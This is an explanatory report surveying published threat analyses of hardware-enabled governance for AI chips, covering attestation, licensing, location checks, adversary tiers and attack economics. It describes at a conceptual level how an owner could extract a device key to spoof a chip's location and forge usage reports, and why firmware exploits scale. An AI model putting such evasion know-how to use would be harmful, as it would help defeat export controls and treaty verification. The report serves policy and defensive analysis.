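# Published threat analyses of hardware-enabled governance for AI chips

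## What hardware-enabled mechanisms do and what a threat analysis must cover

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions, built into or attached to a computer chip, that verify or restrict how or where people use the chip. The proposals concern the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Simple versions already exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone, where on-chip functions block unauthorised applications, and Google, which uses similar functions to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

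iPhone owners mostly don't object to this protection. But a company that owns an export-controlled AI chip may have a great deal to gain by defeating it, and can keep the chip on its own premises for as long as it likes. According to CNAS, manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of such protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Much therefore depends on the threat analysis, which sets out what a system protects, from whom, against which attacks, and under what assumptions.

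### Why chips are a point of control

AI chips are harder to copy and hide than trained AI models, which are files that anyone who has them can duplicate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call chips a "natural node" for governance because their supply chain is extremely concentrated and training a leading model takes huge quantities of them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent in 2023. CNAS infers that only a few allied countries would have to agree for every leading chip to include a hardware-enabled mechanism.

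The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but these controls are hard to enforce because American designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale gives smugglers an opening, according to a researcher who worked on *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and who spoke to Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are unreliable because researchers have to build them from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists happened to uncover. Still, more than ten schemes are on record, and members of Congress have responded by proposing the Chip Security Act, which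 would require location checks on exported chips.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms govern only the chips that contain them, and chips may not stay a bottleneck. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the window of concentrated manufacturing is narrowing. If a second supply chain grows up without the mechanisms, they will cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power even if they work perfectly, which limits how useful they could be. Threat analyses address the separate question of whether an attacker can defeat the mechanisms on the chips that do have them.

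### Verifying use, restricting use and verifying location

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts export checks by whether they concern the chip's location, user or use. For finding weak points, it is more useful to sort mechanisms by what they must provide: evidence of how someone used the chip, a way to stop or limit that use, or evidence of where the chip is.

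Some mechanisms provide evidence about how chips are used. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. CNAS proposes using a trusted execution environment to let the regulator check this without seeing the model. This protected part of the processor isolates a computation and can issue an attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity or the software it is running. Large training runs spread across many chips, so one chip's attestation proves little about the whole run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the attestations of many chips into one claim about the run, such as that it used fewer than some number of arithmetic operations, while keeping the exact number private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible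 AI Development* (2025) also covers checks on how a cluster of chips is configured.

Restriction works more like a software product key. CNAS describes a security module that ties the chip's operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. An authority could withhold the key if it found that the owner had acquired the chip in violation of an export agreement, or if the owner declined a legally required check. The restriction can also be partial. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for instance, requiring a licence only for computations above some threshold.

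Verifying location means testing an owner's claim about where a chip is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) favours a delay-based method, in which servers at known locations time the chip's signed replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. This places the chip within a region, which is sometimes very large.

Designers can combine these functions. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working, or loses some of its capabilities, if nobody can verify its location. A weakness in one function can then undermine another, since anyone who can fake a region-locked chip's location can also unlock it.

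### One chip, from factory to data centre

Suppose an American company designs a chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a cloud provider in Japan buys it.

During manufacture, the chip receives a device key, a secret that only this chip is supposed to hold. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from this chip without learning the secret. Nearly every later step depends on that property. If someone copies the device key, another device can sign in this chip's name. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key.

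The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts it up and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer approves each version with a signing key, and the chip will not load a version that lacks a valid signature. A stolen signing key does far more damage than a stolen device key, which lets a thief impersonate only one chip. The thief could use the signing key to approve firmware for every chip that relies on it, including firmware with the governance function removed. A legitimate holder of the key could also abuse it. Petrie and colleagues, who expected owners to fear arbitrarily restrictive updates, proposed in 2024 that a chip accept new firmware only after a quorum of authorised parties has signed it.

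An enclosure surrounds the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of physical interference that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive one detects the interference and erases the chip's secrets or disables the chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. That example comes from the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design, the subject of both reports by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. FlexHEG also puts a guarantee processor inside the enclosure. This auditable second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the chip and checks rules. Traces of tampering are useful only if somebody looks for them, which makes the inspectors part of the system too. CNAS therefore recommends tamper-evident chips where occasional physical inspections are possible.

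When the Japanese provider buys the chip, someone enters it in a chip registry. IAPS expects an entry to include a unique identifier, the name of the purchaser and the location or country of deployment. Any later resale can make the entry wrong. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes owners.

An installed chip may need a licence to operate. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes one licensing scheme that a firmware update could add to existing chips with suitable security features. Under this scheme, a chip stays disabled unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence issuer can defeat the restriction by licensing the wrong chips, or halt a lawful data centre by withholding licences or breaking down.

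The last component is the landmark server, which sits at a known location and measures how quickly the chip replies. A regulator can use the reply time to work out the region the chip could be in and compare that with its registry entry. The comparison is useful only if the server is where its operator says it is and the operator reports the times honestly. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that the servers be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls.

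Of these seven, only the device key, the firmware and the enclosure travel with the chip. Organisations control the other four (the signing key, the licence issuer, the registry and the landmark server), and an attacker who compromises one of these may not need physical access to the chip.

### The main documents

Most of the published analysis sits in a handful of documents.

- January 2024: *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposed technical limits for exported AI chips, among them a cap on how fast chips exchange data with one another.
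- January 2024: CNAS sketched an architecture around a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years for the hardware security.
- 2024: IAPS compared ways of locating a chip and judged that a delay-based system in pure software would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.
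- August 2024: the flexHEG interim report by Petrie and colleagues proposed chips whose rules several states could set and update together.
- 2025: the three-part flexHEG report, which Petrie and colleagues opened in April with an overview, went on to technical options in Part II and to governance applications in Part III.
- September 2026: CSET concluded that location verification would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but has significant shortcomings that, in its view, have received too little attention.

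### The parts of a threat analysis

A threat analysis begins with what the system protects. A location check must establish that the chip is where its owner says it is, and a licence must preserve the regulator's ability to stop the chip. The owner needs protection too, because anyone who seizes control of a mechanism that can disable a data centre can coerce its owner by threatening to shut it down. Petrie and colleagues devoted an appendix of their interim report to government surveillance and abuse by third parties. Their 2025 design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

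The analysis must then specify who the adversary is, what resources it has, and how much it minds being discovered. A check that deters a company with a reputation to lose may not deter a state that does not care who finds out. Techniques borrowed from other uses may have been designed for different adversaries. According to IAPS, researchers developed most delay-based location schemes to detect cloud companies that quietly move customers' data abroad to save money. Smuggling rings and intelligence services are much harder to catch, and a scheme's success against a cloud company does not show that it would work against them.

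After describing the adversary, a threat analysis must cover the attack surface, which is the set of all points at which an adversary could try to defeat the system. For location checks, IAPS groups attacks by effect into blocking and spoofing. Blocking keeps the chip from reporting or cuts it off from the regulator. Spoofing makes the chip seem to be somewhere else. IAPS gives the hypothetical example of a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad and makes it appear to be about 100 km away, in Gdansk, Poland. A regulator can notice and investigate missing reports, but a successful spoof produces an ordinary-looking reply that gives the regulator no reason to investigate.

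Finally, a threat analysis must list its assumptions, and in particular its trusted parties. A trusted party is a person, organisation or device whose dishonesty or failure would break the guarantee. A licence issuer is trusted in this sense if the restriction fails when the issuer does, even if nobody considers the issuer trustworthy. A December 2024 paper, CNAS (2024), gives Apple's Secure Enclave, the protected part of the company's processors, as a good example and the Clipper chip as a bad one. Clipper was an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, and federal agencies were to hold copies of the keys. Its users' privacy would have depended on those agencies however well the engineers had built the chip.

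### Four grades for a dependency

Two documents that mention the device key can differ greatly in how much detail they give about it, so this report uses four grades to record the difference. The right-hand column applies the grades to one dependency, the device key in a delay-based location check.

| Grade | The document | Example: the device key |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed | works through the dependency's failure | It explains who could extract the key and what a false reply would then do to the location check. |
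| Named | only mentions the dependency | It remarks that the key must stay secret, and moves on. |
| Assumed | relies on the dependency being sound | It accepts every correctly signed reply as coming from the right chip. |
| Absent | does not contain the dependency | It times replies and never gets to how the server knows which chip sent them. |

Tee and Happel earn the top grade here. They consider an attacker with physical access who extracts the key, conclude that this would compromise the location protocol, and propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy. However, a document can analyse a failure without proposing a fix, and their method may not work on a hundred thousand GPUs.

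The flexHEG interim report is a clear case of "named". Petrie and colleagues write that the supply chain for the enclosures and processors would need security and monitoring that satisfy all parties. They suggest random inspections but say they will not discuss the matter in detail. Their design relies on the supply chain, as every design relies on the dependencies it names, but "named" is still the fairer grade because they tell readers that the supply chain must be secured. "Assumed" is for documents that rely on a dependency without raising the question. "Absent" takes the most work to justify because it requires reading the complete document, as a single footnote can overturn it.

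A low grade can reflect a paper's limited scope rather than a mistake. The flexHEG interim report set out to explain a design and judge its feasibility. IAPS presented its location paper as an initial introduction and put the exact placement of landmark servers out of scope. An early proposal can reasonably leave the supply chain or the server map to later work, but the gap starts to matter when a government or company relies on the mechanism and nobody has done that work.

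## How the analyses define the adversary and sufficient security

No protection holds against every attacker forever, so designers have to decide which attackers a protection must withstand. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise an on-chip mechanism, including a company from a friendly country that only wants to avoid a regulation.

### Three adversarial contexts

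CNAS sorts the contexts a chip may face by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to getting caught. In a covertly adversarial context, they will commit substantial resources but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught. IAPS adopted the three categories for its study of chip location, giving examples and a required level of protection for each.

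| Context | Example of an adversary | Protection required | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | US technology companies | Basic security measures | Domestic regulation |
| Covertly adversarial | Shell companies, or firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Exceptionally secure software, hardware or both | Export controls on large international companies |
| Openly adversarial | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Provably secure software, hardware or both | Harder export-control cases and treaty verification |

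Whether GPS is secure enough depends on the adversary. IAPS thinks it might be secure enough for a minimally adversarial company, even though researchers have built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Such a company could easily afford a spoofer, but it holds back because a regulator might catch and punish it and because it has fairly little to gain. IAPS advises against relying on GPS alone when adversaries are more determined.

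The categories assume that adversaries willing to spend more also care less about being discovered. This will often be true, but a small reseller that can close its company after a raid has little money and little to fear. Treating shell companies as covertly adversarial may therefore be too optimistic, since their owners can abandon them once they have sold the chips.

CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department analyse the likely attackers for each export context. The department could license exports to riskier places as chips gained stronger security features. CNAS also proposes a separate government programme to reward outsiders for finding vulnerabilities.

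*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It uses the same three contexts and calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". It also points out that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from other people, whereas a governance mechanism has to withstand attacks by the users themselves.

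They define a tamper-proof measure as one that no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat. A tamper-resistant measure is too expensive for some relevant attackers to defeat, but not for all. By these definitions, the same enclosure could be tamper-proof if the only relevant attackers are resellers, but only tamper-resistant if they also include a state.

The authors present protection against states as a goal that still needs research. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. In 2025, the authors judged that it was not feasible to prove every software component secure in every relevant circumstance. Automated proof may change that, but a proof about software does not cover an attacker who alters the silicon underneath it, so "provably secure" is a very demanding standard for a complete system. Ansari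 quotes the RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues as calling for more research on whether these mechanisms can stay secure when an adversary physically possesses them.

### Six classes of attack in four scenarios

The fullest treatment of adversaries in the flexHEG reports is an appendix by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They list six classes of attack. An adversary might:

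1. exploit a vulnerability in the firmware;
2. exploit a badly specified rule, so that the guarantee processor accepts a workload it should reject;
3. tamper physically with the parts that enforce a limit, for example to reset a count of operations;
4. use a backdoor that somebody inserted during design or manufacture;
5. secretly change how a cluster is connected, for example by adding devices that bridge supposedly separate clusters;
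6. attack the infrastructure that authorises devices, for example by stealing authorisation keys.

A stronger enclosure helps mainly against physical tampering. If the rule is wrong, the owner can still run the forbidden workload even if every component works as its designers intended.

Petrie and Aarne then ask who would mount these attacks in four scenarios. Under domestic oversight, the adversary is an AI developer that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Because any employee could become a whistleblower, Petrie and Aarne expect the developer to involve only a few trusted people. If regulators inspect chips at random, the developer must also make physical tampering hard to spot, or confine it to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. Firmware vulnerabilities are attractive because the developer can claim not to have known about them. Petrie and Aarne compare this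 with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped to modify cars to pass emissions tests incorrectly. That example suggests a company may be able to keep a secret among more people than the scenario assumes.

When states use flexHEG to verify a treaty, they become its adversaries. They could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation. They may also have helped to design and build the device, giving them a chance to plant subtle weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to protect against with confidence. They class these states as covert adversaries, because a state that broke the treaty openly would have no reason to fool the verification system.

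IAPS lists treaty verification under openly adversarial contexts, while Petrie and Aarne treat the state as a covert adversary. The mechanism must be provably secure against an overt adversary, but a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough against a covert one if somebody inspects it. Petrie and Aarne seem to have the better argument for verification, since a state that does not mind discovery can refuse the inspections.

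Treaty enforcement is much harder because the chip must keep enforcing a rule after its owner has decided to break it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly abandons its commitments and assigns thousands of experts to attack the chips. They could look for a flaw to exploit across the whole fleet, or develop a process for disabling the protection on one accelerator after another. Evidence of tampering would not deter this state, because its violation is already public. The chip needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that acts before the attacker can bypass the chip's rules.

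In the fourth scenario, the protection of AI systems, the chip's owner is the victim rather than the adversary. Outsiders or rogue employees want to steal the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and have no interest in lifting a restriction on the owner's chips. Petrie and Aarne note that a single compromised device could be enough for the theft.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

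Ansari reaches a similar standard from a wider survey. Several of the 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy are outside the chip, such as cloud billing records, identity checks on customers and measurements of a data centre's power use. Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection and cloud providers' control over access are deployable. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches still require research and development, although a multilateral treaty would need them most.

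Ansari also divides adversaries into three tiers, this time by who they are:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic, for example through weak firmware checks or by disguising a workload.
- Well-resourced non-state actors work from permissive jurisdictions. They can mount physical attacks on selected chips, including attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.
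- Nation states have specialised laboratories that can examine and alter the circuits of individual chips.

Ansari argues that a mechanism is good enough against commercial and non-state actors if circumventing it costs more than complying. Against states, it is good enough if an attack leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. Ansari models this second standard on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. On this view, the builders of governance hardware do not have to make a chip impossible to alter.

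This argument depends on the state caring whether its tampering is discovered, which Ansari's tiers do not take into account. A state that values its place in a treaty will probably worry about the evidence it leaves, but tamper evidence will not deter a state that has already withdrawn or stop it from defeating an off-switch. Ansari's standard therefore suits verification, but several of the enforcement mechanisms in the taxonomy need a stronger one.

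Ansari also thinks that physical attacks on individual chips do not scale, because altering thousands of them would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state. Petrie and Aarne leave this open, saying it depends on how often a modification succeeds, what equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards had no tamper-responsive enclosure to overcome, so the case doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that people will modify hardware in bulk, despite the labour each device takes, when the result is valuable enough.

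Among state-level threats, Ansari worries most about a compromised supply chain, in which a backdoor spreads through a whole production run. Tamper-evident enclosures offer little protection against this because the attacker does not have to open the finished chip, so there is no tampering for the enclosure to record.

### When cheating costs more than it gains

Petrie and Aarne also accept less than absolute security. They consider a system secure enough when circumventing it is not worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". They rely on technical measures combined with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

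Their historical example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is weak. They say its impromptu inspections made secret violations harder, but the Convention has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The case instead suggests that a treaty without reliable inspections may do little to deter a determined state.

The economic argument has a longer history in computer security. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that criminals who attack ordinary internet users have limited gains and real costs, must expect a profit, and need techniques that work on many targets. Many technically possible attacks are therefore not worth making. A small economic model can extend this reasoning to AI chips.

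Suppose that developing an attack costs a fixed $10 million, applying it costs $20,000 per chip, and each unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real attack. Before the fixed cost, the attacker makes a profit of $10,000 per chip, and so breaks even at 1,000 chips. In general, the break-even number is the fixed cost divided by this per-chip profit.

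| Illustrative case | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| $10 million fixed cost, $20,000 per chip, $30,000 gain per chip | 1,000 chips |
| Fixed cost rises to $50 million | 5,000 chips |
| Cost per chip rises to $28,000 | 5,000 chips |
| Cost per chip rises to $30,000 or more | Never |
| Original fixed cost, almost no cost per chip | 334 chips |

Making the attack five times as expensive to develop has the same result as adding $8,000 to the cost of the work on each chip. Only raising the cost per chip can make the attack unprofitable at every scale. This is why firmware vulnerabilities are so dangerous. Once an attacker has a working exploit, using it on another chip may cost almost nothing, as in the last row of the table, while physical tampering takes new labour for each chip.

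Two suggestions in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* amount to making attackers pay the fixed cost of an attack more often. Owners replace AI chips every few years, so if each new generation fixes the old vulnerabilities, attackers have to start again. Manufacturers could also vary their designs. In the illustrative model, an attack on 5,000 identical chips makes a profit of $40 million. If the chips came in five designs that each needed a separate $10 million attack, the attacker would only break even. However, the authors warn that microscopes and other tools for attacking hardware are getting cheaper.

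The model so far leaves out the risk of getting caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a test for covert adversaries from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which the risk deters cheating when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the gain is $40 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the attacker must stand to lose more than $200 million. A large cloud company might well lose that much if it could no longer buy advanced chips, but a shell company doesn't have that much to lose.

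Random inspections are more likely to catch cheating when more chips have been altered. If the owner of 100,000 chips has altered 1,000 of them, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. The inspector will then discover the cheating if the alteration is visible. If the owner has altered only one chip, the chance of picking it falls to 0.3 percent.

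An attacker stealing weights needs to compromise only one device, which costs $10.02 million under the same illustrative costs. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, each leading developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its efforts, so the weights could easily be worth that price. Raising the cost per chip tenfold, from $20,000 to $200,000, would increase the attacker's total cost by less than 2 percent. Security that makes smuggling unprofitable may therefore do very little to protect a model.

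Limits on cluster size fall in between. The same authors note that an attacker may be able to join separate clusters by compromising a few devices to use as a bridge. If 50 bridge devices are enough, at $20,000 each, the whole attack costs $11 million. If every chip in the joined cluster then becomes worth $30,000 more to its owner, the attack breaks even at 367 chips instead of 1,000. A cost estimate for a governance mechanism therefore has to start from the number of devices the attacker must alter, which can be far smaller than the number the mechanism governs.

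The model suits smugglers and companies better than states. Herley was writing about crime for money, and accepted that defending against every attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings. A state can run an attack at a loss for years. It may also want AI chips for a military advantage that has no market price, so the model's $30,000 figure could be almost any number for such a state.

### Adversaries other than the owner

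In most of these analyses, the attacker is the chip's owner or user. The manufacturer, regulator and verifier mostly appear as the parties that need protection from cheating. Any of these three could also be an adversary, and the analyses differ in how much weight they give this possibility.

Petrie and Aarne give the broadest account of the threat from designers and manufacturers. They consider states that might weaken a device they helped to build, and also states that might use the governance system to sabotage other countries' chips. A hidden function could shut down accelerators on a signal or a timer, or hold back AI development by introducing small, unpredictable errors, in the manner of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The victim of such sabotage is the chip's owner, who would have been safer without the mechanism. The design goals therefore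 rule out secret surveillance and intentional security flaws, and require that third parties be able to check the system.

Regulators get less attention as adversaries. A regulator that shuts down a lawful data centre by withholding its licences abuses the mechanism without circumventing it, so it does not fit CNAS's definition of an adversary, although CNAS does reject secret monitoring and back doors. IAPS likewise defines its adversaries as actors who want to get around geographic restrictions or avoid inspections. In Petrie and Aarne's domestic scenario, the developer is the only adversary, even though their design would require several stakeholders to approve a rule change.

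Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture the regulator, that officials could suppress academic and open-source research, and that authoritarian governments could abuse their control over computing. But Ansari discusses these dangers under political feasibility, outside the three tiers of adversary, and so doesn't assess what a hostile regulator could do to a chip or which defence would be sufficient, as is done for the other attackers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses government overreach, and lists licensing by several parties among its questions for further research.

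Rival states have obvious reasons to distrust a verifier. Each side will fear that the other has tampered with any chip it supplies, and Petrie and Aarne accept that there may be no body that every state trusts to inspect its AI programme. They propose a guarantee processor that all sides can audit.

Other researchers try to avoid relying on a chip that all parties must trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the owner to the exact data. An auditor can later demand the data behind a hash, and the owner must send it to a facility that checks compliance while preserving privacy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence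 Research Institute (MIRI), describes a related design in which signing keys and tamper-evident seals are never the only defence. The design depends on guards and inspectors to ensure that the right devices are in place and correctly wired.

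## Device keys and proof of a chip's identity

Most proposals still rely on a device key, because a remote regulator can tell only from the signature whether a reply came from a GPU in Tokyo or from an ordinary computer beside it.

Attestation uses a device key as evidence of a chip's identity, in five steps. Someone places a key in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it. Later, a verifier sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate or a table of known keys. Each step depends on someone's honesty, and most steps involve different people.

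### Placing the key and vouching for it

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, describes three basic ways to give a device its private key, which differ in who has a chance to copy the key.

The device can generate the key itself, so the key never leaves it and nobody in the factory sees it. This only works if the device has a good source of random numbers. If its numbers are predictable, an outsider may be able to work out the key without touching the device. Richardson cites a successful attack of this kind.

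Alternatively, factory equipment can generate the key and write it into the device. This makes it easier to ensure that the key is random, and the assembly line does not have to wait for a certificate. But dishonest staff or compromised equipment could keep a copy. Installing each key as soon as it is generated, and never storing it, leaves much less time for copying but loses most of the time saved.

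In the third method, the silicon supplier puts a secret seed into each chip and sends the device manufacturer a copy. The chip and the manufacturer each compute the same key from the seed, and the manufacturer should then destroy its copies of the seed and the key. Richardson considers the delivery of the seeds, often in batches by courier, the least secure step.

Whichever method the manufacturer uses, other companies may handle the chip after the key is installed. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, packaging, testing and similar steps may give as many as ten parties access to a chip before delivery. Anyone who copies the key at this stage can use it for as long as verifiers accept it.

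The manufacturer then signs a certificate linking the chip's public key to its serial number. Manufacturers usually use a root key, which they keep offline, to approve one or more subordinate keys, which in turn sign the certificates of individual devices. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI workloads in trusted execution environments, explains how this works on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The GPU returns two public keys, one for attestation and one for device identity. Together with certificates obtained through Nvidia's driver, these keys form a chain that a verifier can follow to confirm that Nvidia made the GPU.

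A thief who obtains the manufacturer's certifying key can impersonate chips without extracting anything from one. Richardson notes that the thief can invent new identities or attach an existing identity to the thief's own key. A dishonest manufacturer, or an honest one under orders from its government, could do the same. If the identity is invented, the verifier would accept correct signatures as coming from a chip that does not exist.

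Manufacturers can also lose a root key, for instance in a fire or when the only person who knows a password dies. Existing certificates remain trustworthy, but the manufacturer can no longer issue new ones. To guard against both theft and loss, organisations often split a key among several people so that any *k* of *n* pieces can rebuild it. A thief then needs *k* pieces, and losing *n* − *k* + 1 pieces destroys the key. If any three of five pieces can rebuild the key, a thief needs three, and losing three destroys it. Requiring four of the five makes theft harder, but losing two pieces is then enough to destroy the key.

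### The challenge, the signature and the check

To check a chip, the verifier sends it a number that has never been used before, and the chip must include this number in the reply it signs. Otherwise the owner could record one valid reply, move the chip, and play back the recording at every later check. The numbers also have to be unpredictable, or the owner could collect signatures in advance. The verifier's staff must therefore be trusted, because an employee who leaked next month's numbers would let the owner do this.

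The chip then signs the challenge together with a report on its state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the report as a signed measurement of the software that the hardware loaded at launch. In the tested system, a remote party needs two such reports, one from the Intel processor that hosts the workload and one from the Nvidia GPU. A claim about the workload therefore depends on two companies' keys and on the low-level firmware that takes the measurements. An attacker who controls that firmware may be able to make a chip sign a false report with its genuine key.

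Finally, the verifier checks the signature, the certificates that support it, and whether any of those certificates have been revoked. A careless verifier may accept a key that its owner has reported stolen. A dishonest verifier can approve a chip that failed the checks or reject a lawful chip that passed them.

A verifier can look up the chip's public key in a table instead of following a chain of certificates. Petrie and Aarne describe such a lookup for flexHEG clusters, where each guarantee processor must have the others' public keys before it sends them data. It can request the keys, and permission to connect, from an outside governance system or consult a table stored locally. Petrie and Aarne say the manufacturer would typically supply this table, and that Nvidia already supports such checks for machines with no outside connection.

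Rival states might not accept a table from one American company. Petrie and Aarne would prefer a service that the states maintain together. They suggest that an easy way to build it is for every party that monitors the manufacturing process to publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. If one table lists a different key for a chip, everybody can see the disagreement, so no single party can swap a key unnoticed. Publishing the tables reveals no secrets because the keys in them are public. The tables could also reveal that a factory had put the same key into two chips.

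However, the comparison covers only the public half of each key. If a factory worker has copied a chip's private key, the tables will still match, because every accurate table will list the same public key. They will also match if all the monitors copied their entries from the manufacturer's database instead of reading them from the chips. Petrie and Aarne do not specify how the monitors would collect the keys or which table would prevail in a dispute, so the proposal is a good safeguard against false entries but still needs a procedure for both.

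### How a copied key defeats both kinds of claim

Suppose a company has registered a GPU in Tokyo. It extracts the device key, loads it into a cheap computer in the same building, and ships the GPU to Shanghai. When a landmark server sends a challenge, the computer signs it and answers quickly, so the GPU appears to be in Tokyo. If the regulator also requires reports on how the company uses the GPU, the computer can sign false ones, for example that the GPU is idle or running an approved workload.

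The location claim and the usage report both depend on the same key, so an attacker who copies it can falsify both and make them consistent. A regulator therefore cannot rely on comparing the two to catch false locations, and needs evidence that does not depend on the key, such as an inspector's visit or the building's electricity consumption.

The damage can spread beyond the copied chip. In the flexHEG cluster design, each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with one session key, which it shares with every intended recipient. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who compromises one processor obtains the session keys of every processor that sends to it, and could read or forge their transmissions. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past transmissions with their private keys, which the attacker would not have. These signatures would expose forged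 messages but not stop the attacker from reading genuine ones.

Copying a device's key leaves two devices with one identity, but whether this exposes the attacker depends on who copied the key. If a thief steals an honest company's key, the company's GPU keeps answering challenges. If the thief's device also answers, a verifier may receive replies from two places too far apart for one chip to have sent both. Usage reports might also add up to more work than one chip can do.

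In the Tokyo case, the owner is the attacker and can keep the GPU in Shanghai off the verifier's network. The verifier then hears from only one device per identity and sees no duplicate. A duplicate would appear only if the owner made a mistake, or if the Shanghai buyer also had to prove the GPU's identity to a second verifier and the two verifiers compared records. An inspector who went to Tokyo and asked to see the GPU would discover the fraud more reliably than any search for duplicates.

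### Protecting the key from the chip's owner

The published analyses agree that the device key must stay secret, but they differ in how thoroughly they examine this requirement. According to IAPS, each chip would need its own secret key, stored in a trusted platform module (a small security processor) or something similar. IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably serve this purpose after a firmware update, and suggests borrowing authentication methods from mobile phone networks. It leaves the nature and location of the keys, and the protocol for using them, to future work.

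This matters for IAPS's main finding, that a pure-software location check is feasible in the near future. The timing part may well need only software, but the check is no stronger than the existing module's protection of its secret key from the chip's owner.

Trusted execution environments were developed around cloud computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that these environments separate the company running a chip from both the company securing it and the customer whose data is on it. The customer wants protection from the cloud provider's software and staff. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, describes a customer who distrusts the cloud provider as the operator of the software that manages virtual machines, but trusts the provider not to attack the chip physically.

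This trade-off is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Microsoft, but not for a regulator who suspects the chip's owner. Nvidia's Confidential Computing technology is similarly not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to an August 2025 company white paper that Tee and Happel cite. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says the whole field has moved in this direction, accepting weaker physical protection in return for very low overhead.

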